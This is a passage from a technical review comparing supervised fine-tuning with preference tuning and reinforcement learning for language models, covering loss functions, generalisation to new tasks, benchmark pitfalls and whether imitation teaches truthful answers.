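Plain probability was much better in mathematics, about equal in medicine and useless for the puzzles. When a model already predicts most of a solution well, the few tokens to which it gives low probability are often arbitrary wording or mistakes. Log loss that skipped every token below 20% raised the Qwen mathematics model to 38.2, slightly more than plain probability did. In an experiment with a smaller Qwen model, the least probable 10% of tokens accounted for most of the damage from log loss. But a model that can't yet do the task gives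 nearly every token a low probability, so it learns nothing from a loss that ignores those tokens.

General instruction tuning followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 base models with each loss and compared the results on AlpacaEval. Log loss gave better results at 3 billion parameters, and plain probability did at 14 billion. The best loss for making an assistant may therefore change as base models improve.

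This is the clearest evidence that training with the standard loss, log loss, gets less from demonstrations than it could. The alternative used no comparisons, rewards or attempts by the model, so part of the apparent weakness of imitation comes from log loss. But changing the training text can remove the same weakness. Xiong's team also got a large gain in mathematics from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training it on its own correct answers with log loss. A model's own answers contain few tokens to which it assigns very low probability, which may be one reason log loss works well on them.

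### When a reward model should add nothing

DPO fits a model directly to people's verdicts, while RLHF first fits a reward model to the verdicts and then trains the model to score well on it. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that both methods produce the same model under idealised conditions. The "likelihood" in the title is the probability of the recorded verdicts, not of the tokens in a demonstration.

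The argument is short if we leave out the penalty for drift. A direct method uses the model's own log-probability as its score for an answer, so that

$$r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

and adjusts $\pi$ until these scores predict the verdicts as well as possible. Call the result $\hat\pi$. Now suppose a developer trains a separate reward model that can express exactly the same sets of scores. The best fit to the verdicts is the same as before, so the reward model learns $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied answers then has the optimum

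$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r(y)}}{Z(x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

and returns the model that the direct method had already found. The same holds with DPO's penalty for drift, if the network can represent the best solution. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and, crucially, that reward models and language models are equally expressive. That is roughly true in practice, because developers usually build both from the same network.

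A related theorem concerns the next-token loss itself. In a method called SPIN, the model trains to prefer each demonstration to an answer it has just written. Swamy and colleagues show that a simple version of this makes the same average update as SFT. The model's own answers contribute nothing, because

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x) = \nabla\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

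Training a model to make all of its own answers less likely, good and bad alike, has no net effect. The rejected answers in Geng's experiments came from a different, weaker model, so they could carry information that a model's own unjudged answers can't.

### Why the reward model helps anyway

The theory did not hold in an experiment by Swamy and colleagues, who trained small open models called Pythia on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon's team had used. They trained one version directly on the human judgments with DPO. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same judgments, sampled 25 summaries per post from the model being trained, and applied DPO to the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest. Both versions started from the same model and took the same number of training steps. When GPT-4o judged the summaries, the second version's win rate was 10 to 12 points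 higher, whether the team used all the human judgments or only a fraction of them.

Both versions used the same loss, so the gap between them isn't evidence that another loss is better. The gap came from training on the model's own summaries, as ranked by the reward model. This is surprising, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the human judgments it was trained on.

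The team tested several explanations for the advantage. Both versions had the same penalty for drifting from their starting point, so a difference in drift seems an unlikely cause. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the result, which suggests that extra samples didn't help by making the optimisation easier. The advantage remained when all the summaries came from a single model, so reward models' better use of varied data doesn't seem to explain it. Reward models did generalise better to unfamiliar summaries, but they also predicted verdicts better on familiar ones, which better generalisation doesn't explain. The team acknowledges that these experiments don't completely rule out any of the factors.

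Their own explanation is that judging is easier to learn than generating. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires the right choice at every junction. Likewise, a reward model gives a finished summary one score, while a language model has to give every token a suitable probability, which depends on everything that could follow. A network may therefore learn to judge summaries well from a set of verdicts too small to teach it to write them well directly. Reinforcement learning then looks for a model that scores well with that judge, which is a smaller search.

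If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. When summaries had only two words, sampling and ranking improved on ordinary DPO by about one point at most. The advantage disappeared when they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order. A judge would have to memorise the reference summaries to apply this formula, and a model that had memorised them could write them out.

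They also found that a reward model much smaller than the writing model chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the writing model, which fits the idea that judging is simple. But the two failed cases could have other causes. Two-word summaries may leave little room to improve on DPO, and a reward model without access to the reference summary may predict ROUGE-L poorly. The explanation has held up in more tests than its rivals, but only on one task with small models.

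### Do errors compound with length?

If imitation errors compound, as Stiennon's team argued, long outputs should be especially hard to imitate. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how fast the damage could grow for a learner that copies an expert's action at each of $H$ steps. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and may get every later step wrong after that. The expected number of bad steps is then roughly

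$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

If a model makes one mistake per 10,000 tokens on average, and every token after a mistake is also bad, a 1,000-token answer would contain about 50 bad tokens on average and a 2,000-token answer nearly 200. If mistakes did not affect later tokens, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) accept in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this can happen, but show that log loss avoids it under certain conditions. They start from the fact that minimising log loss fits the distribution of whole answers, and the standard guarantee for such a fit does not get worse as answers get longer.

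The other step in their proof concerns the first mistake. Until the learner and a deterministic expert first disagree, they have written exactly the same text. The chance that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whether one follows the learner's text or the expert's. Training on the expert's text can control that chance directly, so there is no extra cost for the learner's unfamiliar text. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

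$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ the highest possible total reward for a sequence, and $|\Pi|$ the number of different models that training could produce. The length $H$ does not appear. If a judge gives a whole answer between 0 and 1, then $R$ is 1 and a longer answer is no harder to imitate by this measure.

The result assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. It also assumes a limit on total reward that doesn't grow with length. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R$ equals $H$ and length matters again, though linearly instead of quadratically. Finally, the result assumes a deterministic expert, and people who write demonstrations are not deterministic. For an expert who varies, the shortfall can shrink only with the square root of $n$, so halving it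 takes four times as many demonstrations. If rewards also add up step by step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. No imitation method can avoid this in general, even one that asks the expert to correct the learner's own attempts.

The formula also gives no useful estimate of how many demonstrations an assistant needs. If every setting of 7 billion 16-bit parameters counts as a separate model, the formula guarantees nothing until there are about 600 billion demonstrations. It is valuable because it shows that length alone doesn't make imitation fail. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the learner's shortfall did not grow with the number of steps. Simplified tests with language models mostly showed the same result, though less clearly.

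The assumption that the network can represent the expert is the one most likely to fail. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when it does, the error from log loss can grow in proportion to the answer's length, even if a good model is available. For answers of several hundred tokens, if the best available model has a squared distance of 0.001 from the expert, training with log loss may produce one whose squared distance is hundreds of times greater. This could affect a small model that imitates a much more capable one, or a model that learns from a demonstrator with information it doesn't have.

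Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case, including the alternatives that Li's team tested. Other imitation methods could avoid it in principle, but Rohatgi's team shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to doing so for one simple class of models. These results concern learning from demonstrations alone, so they do not limit methods that reward whole answers.

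### An experiment that would isolate the loss

Only Li's team changed the loss and nothing else, and they used demonstrations without judgments of quality. In the other studies, Geng's SFT models were not trained on the rejected answers, RLSR's model was trained on different text from the SFT model it was compared with, and Swamy's two versions used the same loss.

A decisive experiment would start from one base model, after a little SFT, and a fixed set of response pairs with the preferred response marked in each. One copy of the model would train on the pairs with DPO. A second would train on the same pairs with the next-token loss, using the labels that Korbak's team used, so that each rejected response was marked as bad. A third would train with the next-token loss on the preferred responses only. The researchers would tune each method equally well, give each the same computing power,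 and score the results with both a length-controlled judge and tests that a program can mark. If the second copy matched DPO, the advantage of preference tuning would come from the extra information in the pairs. If DPO still did better, the loss itself would matter.

Researchers would then repeat the comparison with answer pairs written by people, by a stronger model and by the model itself. For each source, they would also fit a reward model to the same verdicts and use it to train two more copies. The first would be trained with reinforcement learning. For the second, they would sample the same number of new answers, keep those the reward model scored highest, and train on them with the next-token loss. If Swamy's explanation is right, both copies should beat direct training on the verdicts for long answers, but neither should for very short ones. Because both copies would use the same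 reward model and the same number of sampled answers, any difference between them would show what reinforcement learning adds.

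## Whether imitation carries over to new tasks

People ask an assistant for things that aren't in its training data, so what it learns has to work on unfamiliar requests too. Many researchers think imitation fails at this, a view summed up in the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Other teams have since rerun comparisons of SFT and RL and traced much of the failure to narrow data, short training runs and faulty software.

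### A card game with new rules

One of Chu's tests was a card game called General Points, in which the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. SFT models played well under the old rule but badly under the new one, while models that had continued with reinforcement learning handled the change better. The team saw the same pattern in a navigation task, where models learned to steer by compass directions and then had to use relative ones, such as left and right. The reinforcement learning models had all started with SFT, so the experiment compared SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

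Huan, Li and colleagues found a similar contrast in the same year with more realistic training. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. Reinforcement learning made the models better at other reasoning tasks and at tasks that need little reasoning, while SFT often made them worse at the latter.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal taught models new tasks by both methods and found that SFT did more damage to what the models could already do. Their explanation is that SFT moves a model's probabilities further. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be written as

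$$D = \sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is also the average size of RLHF's penalty for drift, before multiplying by $\beta$.

In the earlier filtering example, removing the wrong answer raised the probabilities of the two right ones from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, which moved the model a distance of 0.92. Imitating a demonstrator who always gives the rarer right answer would move it 2.30. If the demonstrator always gave a right answer that the old model gave once in a thousand attempts, the distance would be 6.9. The new model is always right in all three cases. Reinforcement learning tends towards the nearest solution because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives, while a demonstrator may write in any way. Since all tasks share the same parameters, a larger move on one task is more likely to disturb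 the others.

This explanation concerns who writes the answers rather than the training loss, because next-token training on the filtered answers also gives a distance of 0.92.

### Following instructions that no longer apply

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reused the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They first trained models on correct moves without any reasoning. In training, the prompt always called the moves up, down, left and right. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 98% of familiar puzzles but none in which the prompt gave the moves other names, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

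To see what had gone wrong, the team built a test in which the prompt gave the new names for the moves but the program accepted only the old ones. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban and was just ignoring the line that named the moves. That line had been identical in every training example, so using it could not have lowered the loss.

The remedy was to vary the line. For each training example the team picked four random words as the names of the moves. Separately, they tried demonstrations that included worked reasoning before the move. These are the percentages of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved:

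| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on moves, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| Brief SFT, then reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed moves. They did not help with harder puzzles, but worked reasoning did. Yu and colleagues list several other studies in which models fine-tuned without written reasoning performed or generalised poorly. Lin's team also tried a penalty that kept the SFT model close to its starting point, in line with *RL's Razor*. This helped with renamed moves, but less than varied prompts did.

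The result for renamed moves is strong evidence against the slogan. The demonstrations came from a search program rather than a model trained with rewards, and training used the ordinary next-token loss. The result also fits LIMA's finding that varied prompts matter. But the developer has to vary in training whatever will change later, which is easier for a puzzle with four moves than for an assistant.

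The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. In Sokoban, the model was rewarded for matching the search program's move rather than for solving the puzzle, so the reinforcement learning was itself fairly imitative. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved only 43% of even the familiar puzzles. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the team had trained on each game with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct answers. Reinforcement learning also did better than imitation when the card game had five cards instead of four. The Llama model solved 37% of hands after reinforcement learning and 23% after the best SFT.

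### A dip, then a recovery

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, asked whether Huan's team had stopped training too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B had written the solutions, with long reasoning before each answer, and a program had removed the wrong ones. After one epoch the results looked much like Huan's, with a large gain in mathematics, small gains elsewhere and worse instruction following. The team then continued for eight epochs. These are average scores over three runs:

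| Test | Before training | 20 updates | 80 updates (one epoch) | 640 updates (eight epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

Every score fell at first, then rose above where it started. Researchers who stopped after one epoch would have concluded that training on mathematics harms instruction following.

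The lengths of the answers suggest that the model learned to reason at length before it learned how to finish. Its responses to IFEval instructions averaged 3,700 tokens before training and 28,300 after 20 updates. The limit was 32,768, so most of them must have been very long. By the end, the average was back to 3,800. If the model did learn in that order, much of the dip came from failing to deliver an answer rather than from a loss of skill.

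The learning rate matters as well as the length of training. With a fifth of the learning rate, one epoch left the IFEval score at 40.5%. Repeating examples also worked better than adding new ones when the number of updates was the same. Eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. These results make LIMA's fifteen passes through a thousand examples seem more reasonable. But sixteen epochs at a high, constant learning rate lowered scores on most tests, including mathematics.

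### Good data and a capable base model

Long training did not rescue poor demonstrations. Ren's team gave the same base model three other datasets of similar size. One had the same solutions with the long reasoning cut out. Another had solutions written by people to the same problems, which were often short and skipped steps. The last had long reasoning about Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target:

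| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning and solution | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Solution only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| People's solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

(The paper gives the base model's GPQA score as 44.1% here and 41.8% elsewhere. The gain is large either way.)

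Training on the human solutions made the model worse at everything in the table, even mathematics. Researchers who judged SFT by data like this would naturally have concluded that it doesn't generalise.

The most surprising result comes from Countdown, a game that involves only basic arithmetic. Training on it raised the model's science score by nine points, though it can't have taught the model any science. Ren and colleagues think the model learned procedures, such as trying another route or checking a result, and applied them elsewhere. This is transfer by imitation, though it also fits the view that training mostly brings out what a base model can already do.

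Weaker models gained much less. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for the same eight epochs on mathematics. Its score fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA, although it improved on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. At the end of training, it was still writing about 17,000 tokens per mathematics problem. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then imitated the wording of a careful check without doing one, repeating "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached its length limit.

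The team also ran reinforcement learning on the 14B base model, with the same problems and the same number of updates. That version scored 51.2% on GPQA and 44.0% on LiveCodeBench, well behind SFT. On IFEval it scored 65.9% or 69.7%, depending on how the reward treated the answer's format, compared with 68.9% for SFT. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a fair comparison of the two losses, because they did not match computing power. The SFT model also learned from a stronger model's solutions, while the reinforcement learning model learned only from its own attempts.

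### Matching the number of attempts

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, criticized the earlier comparisons for a different reason. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, but in SFT it is usually given only one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. They then used the same number of solutions for SFT, about 138,000. They also matched the number of correct solutions, so the SFT model imitated 39,623 right solutions and 98,641 wrong ones.

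The solutions came from Qwen3-14B, which is a stronger model, from the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had just been through reinforcement learning, or from a mixture. These are average scores on 12 tests of subjects other than mathematics, where the base model scored 33.8 and reinforcement learning 43.8:

| Who wrote the solutions | One correct solution per problem | About 138,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|
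| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The model trained by reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% that model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With enough solutions from the right source, SFT carried over to other subjects as well as reinforcement learning did. The evidence that it did better is weak, because its lead of 0.6 points is about one standard error, each score comes from a single training run, and the team picked the best of several mixtures using these same tests. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half and led by 0.1 points.

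The top row is the main problem for Hou's argument. When SFT used the same number of solutions from a stronger model, it scored seven points below reinforcement learning. It caught up only when it copied a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so its success, like that of other distillation, relied on feedback given to the model it copied.

The wrong solutions did no apparent harm. When the team replaced about 10,000 of them with correct ones, the average went from 43.7 to 43.4. Two language models that graded a sample of the wrong solutions judged the reasoning mostly sound in 82% and 91% of them, which would explain the lack of harm. Even so, if the final answers hardly matter, the student probably learns a way of working, or a way of presenting answers, that it applies to other subjects.

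### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include more ways to solve a problem. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, from factoring to the pigeonhole principle, and most were rare. When the team left the rarer methods out of the training data, the student model used them correctly on MMLU-Pro 40 times instead of 108. This shows that student models copy methods they have seen, but the team did not report how much the overall score changed.

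They also prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer. Each problem has $K$ correct answers, one common in the demonstrations and the others rare. A new problem contains the clue for only one of them. For large $K$, SFT almost always succeeds if that answer made up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations, and succeeds at most half the time if it made up less than $1/K$. Reinforcement learning succeeds in every case, because each correct answer earns the same reward and the model learns them all equally.

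In the proof, reinforcement learning follows the exact average reward, so it can't miss a rare answer by failing to sample it. In practice, models tend to settle on a few answers, as Xiong's team saw with filtering and Kirk's team saw with RLHF.

Differences in training material may explain why Hou's results also seem to clash with Ren's over repetition. When Hou and colleagues held computing power fixed, training on many different solutions worked better than repeating fewer solutions. Ren's model had to learn a long style of reasoning that was foreign to it, which may take several passes, whereas Hou's solutions came mostly from a model closely related to the student.

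### Scores below guessing

In Hou's results, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro after SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%, and lost knowledge alone would not explain the result. The most likely reason is that the marking program could not find an answer in most of the model's responses.

This could happen in at least two ways. Training on long solutions may have made the model run past the length limit, as Ren's model did early on. Hou's team trained for a single epoch at a low learning rate, the conditions under which Ren's team saw the dip at its worst. Alternatively, the model may have learned to present its answer in the form used for mathematics when the program required another.

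The base model's score looks questionable too. Hou's team measured 9.2% for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro. Ren's team prompted the same model to reason and put the letter of its answer in a box, and measured 34.8% on a sample of the questions. So a good part of the jump from 9.2% to 45.7% after reinforcement learning may also come from the model giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, MMLU-Pro+, have a large effect on the averages. Leaving both out changes the comparison for models trained on one solution per problem:

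| Model | All 12 tests | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on solutions from the model trained by reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on 70% of those, 30% Qwen3-14B's | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 | 44.7 |

On the other ten tests, SFT on the 70/30 mixture did as well as reinforcement learning before the team matched anything. This undermines both the slogan and Hou's emphasis on the number of solutions. If the extra data only raised the two MMLU-Pro scores to the level of reinforcement learning, that would account for about three quarters of the rise from 38.7 to 43.7.

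The transfer from reinforcement learning was itself narrow. Four of the 12 tests accounted for nearly 90% of the total gain. These were the two versions of MMLU-Pro, a set of hard reasoning puzzles and a planning test. The base model had scored only 10.9 on the puzzles. The average gain on the other eight tests was 1.7 points.

### Two bugs in the software

Several teams have reported that their methods for mixing demonstrations and reinforcement learning in a single stage beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these comparisons relied on SFT models trained with faulty software.

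Training software often splits a batch into pieces and adds up the adjustments from each piece before it changes the model. In one memory-saving mode, a widely used library called DeepSpeed used only the adjustments from the first piece. A second bug, in other software, averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages, which gives too much weight to tokens in pieces with little text. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0 on six tests. Nearly all of the gain came from fixing the DeepSpeed bug.

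The bugs affected the SFT baselines but mostly spared the mixed methods, which ran on other software. With correct code, training on about 46,000 solutions by DeepSeek R1 gave these results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | Six mathematics tests | Three tests of science and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT, the best mixed method | 53.2 | 62.5 |

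The old two-stage recipe won in mathematics, even with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500. SRFT kept its lead on the other tests, so the simple recipe did not win everywhere. (The figures for SRFT are the ones its developers reported.)

SRFT's developers also compared it with a weak SFT model, but this one was weak because they had used a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size. When Limozin's team copied those settings, SFT averaged 48.3 on the six tests instead of 53.8. This agrees with Ren's finding that the effects of undertraining can easily be mistaken for a limit of SFT. The software Hou's team used still had the second bug when Limozin's team wrote their paper, so the SFT scores Hou's team reported may also be slightly too low.

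The benefit of the first stage is clearest for Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics. It averaged 33.9 with SFT alone, 43.7 with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and 21.5 with the best mixed method. After SFT, the model began reinforcement learning earning about 60% of the possible reward. The mixed methods began near zero, and one of them, LUFFY, hardly improved over 500 steps. The model needed demonstrations first because it otherwise had too few successes to reward.

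Reinforcement learning then added 4.8 points in mathematics for the Qwen model and 7.5 points on the other tests, though it trained only on mathematics. Most of the 7.5-point gain came from GPQA, where the score rose from 24.6% to 40.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so the SFT model was doing no better than guessing. Some of its answers may have been incomplete, because Limozin's team cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, and Ren's model was still averaging about 9,000 on GPQA after eight epochs. Reinforcement learning would immediately penalise unfinished solutions, because they earn no reward. The next-token loss would not, because it is computed on the training examples rather than on the model's own answers.

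R1's demonstrations also carried the influence of rewards into the first stage, and Limozin's main comparison has no model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

### From mathematics to an assistant's work

Nearly all this evidence comes from models trained on mathematics or puzzles and then tested on tasks with a single right answer. Hou's 12 tests include healthcare exams, physical common sense and flight booking, but none uses an open-ended request or a conversation.

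Ren's team did test part of an assistant's work, following instructions, and found less support for transfer there. Scores on IFEval, which tests this skill, recovered for Qwen3-14B but not for every model. Eight epochs of training on mathematics raised the score of Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM base model, on the science questions in GPQA from 31.6% to 50.2%, but lowered its IFEval score from 55.2% to 42.3%. InternLM2.5-20B also gained on GPQA and lost on IFEval, so training that helps a model answer science questions evidently does not always help it follow instructions.

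The best demonstrations for training a helpful general assistant also differ from those that transfer reasoning most widely. Training Qwen3-14B on long reasoning gave the best scores in mathematics, programming and science. Training it on the same solutions without the reasoning gave a better IFEval score (71.7% against 68.9%) and better answers to AlpacaEval's everyday requests (2.11 against 1.42, as scored by a reward model). Long reasoning also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests.

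Kirk's 2023 comparison of SFT and RLHF is more relevant to the question because it covered the kind of writing that people ask assistants for. It found that RLHF generalised better than SFT on that writing. The later replies give good reasons to repeat the study with more varied prompts, longer training and several demonstrations per request, but they tested those changes on reasoning tasks.

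## Whether imitation teaches truthfulness and refusal

Most tests of transfer score whether an answer is right, but a useful assistant also has to admit when it doesn't know something and refuse requests it shouldn't carry out. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that demonstrations can teach a model to answer as if it knows something when it doesn't. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out the argument in more detail and concluded that truthful answers require reinforcement learning.

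### The demonstrator can't see what the model knows

In Schulman's example, reported by The Decoder, one demonstration pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model learned the genre in pretraining, the demonstration trains it to state what it has learned. Another demonstration pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model never learned that name, the same loss trains it to name a film anyway.

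The model may just memorise the new pair, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful. Developers want demonstrations to affect how the model answers other questions, and if this one does, it teaches the model to make something up. The argument applies only to questions the model must answer from memory, not to summarising a text in the prompt or writing a story.

A model can also learn the opposite mistake, withholding what it knows, if a demonstrator writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered. This can easily happen when one model copies another, because the two will have learned different facts. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already described both errors and warned that the first happens silently. The model guesses the missing information and continues as confidently as the demonstrator who had it.

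Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of every 100 questions and has a 5% chance of guessing each of the others. Suppose too that it can learn to tell the two groups apart. These are the results we would expect on 100 new questions after different kinds of training:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator answers everything correctly | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| Demonstrator doesn't know 20 answers, unrelated to the model's gaps | 50 | 30 | 20 |
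| Demonstrations say "I don't know" exactly where the model doesn't know | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Reward of 1 for right, −1 for wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | 60 | 0 | 40 |

In the first case, every demonstration contains an answer, so any probability the model gives to "I don't know" only raises the loss. In the second, the model learns to say "I don't know" a fifth of the time whether or not it knows the answer, so it withholds 12 answers it knows and still guesses at 32 it doesn't. With the reward, a guess earns 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 on average, while saying "I don't know" earns 0. Nobody has to find out in advance what the model knows, because its wrong answers show where its knowledge is missing.

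Goldberg defines reinforcement learning to include any method that scores the model's own answers. This includes rejection sampling, even though it uses the next-token loss. The argument is therefore about whether training depends on what the particular model knows, not which loss it uses.

Commenters on Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning the whole network might teach it the missing facts, as pretraining does. They also said that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the supervised models made up facts less often than the RLHF models. Another commenter replied that this was true only of the largest model.

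### ChatGPT's style without its accuracy

Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, that is, produce more plausible falsehoods. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained such models for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), starting from LLaMA and using the next-token loss. Most of their data came from about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They added about 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers.

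Crowd workers compared the copies' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's and rated about 70% of the copies' answers equal or better. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the copy trained on the most data did so 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and 98% of that copy's.

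Accuracy was another matter. These are scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions answered by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its content was completely wrong. Workers without relevant expertise could easily miss the errors, which is another reason not to infer accuracy from win rates.

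The experiment is only weak evidence for the mismatch argument. The test requires an exact match with a short answer, so a model that has learned to chat may score poorly on facts it knows. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between the conversational data and the benchmarks. The short factual answers also came from ChatGPT and presumably included facts LLaMA didn't know, yet training on them raised the scores.

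### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

To test the argument properly, researchers need to establish which facts a model has learned before they fine-tune it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a PaLM 2 base model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown only if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

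The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 epochs, when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, which had done almost no harm. After 50 epochs it had learned everything, and its accuracy had fallen. With equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the fall was from 43.0% to 38.8%. A simple formula fitted the results well:

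$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. When half the set is known and half unknown, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% after the model learns only the known half, and falls to 36.4% once it learns the unknown half too.

The damage was worst when every training fact was unknown. Accuracy on questions where the base model's most likely answer had always been correct fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

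These were errors on questions the model could answer, whereas Schulman expected invented answers to questions it couldn't. Gekhman and colleagues think the model had learned a general habit of answering without relying on its knowledge, because the errors spread to kinds of question absent from training. Learning where some places are, for example, could cause mistakes about who founded a company. But the new answers may also have interfered with the old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that, after a model learns new facts, it gives the new answers a higher probability even in irrelevant contexts.

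Fine-tuning can teach a model missing facts, as the commenter expected and as Raghavendra's team found with recent news. But in this experiment the model learned them slowly and lost some of the facts it already had. Developers can avoid most of this damage by removing unknown facts from the fine-tuning data or by stopping training early. Gekhman's team reports that Meta tried to match Llama 3's instruction data to what the model had learned in pretraining. Stopping early fits less well with the reasoning experiments by Ren's team, in which models needed several passes through the data.

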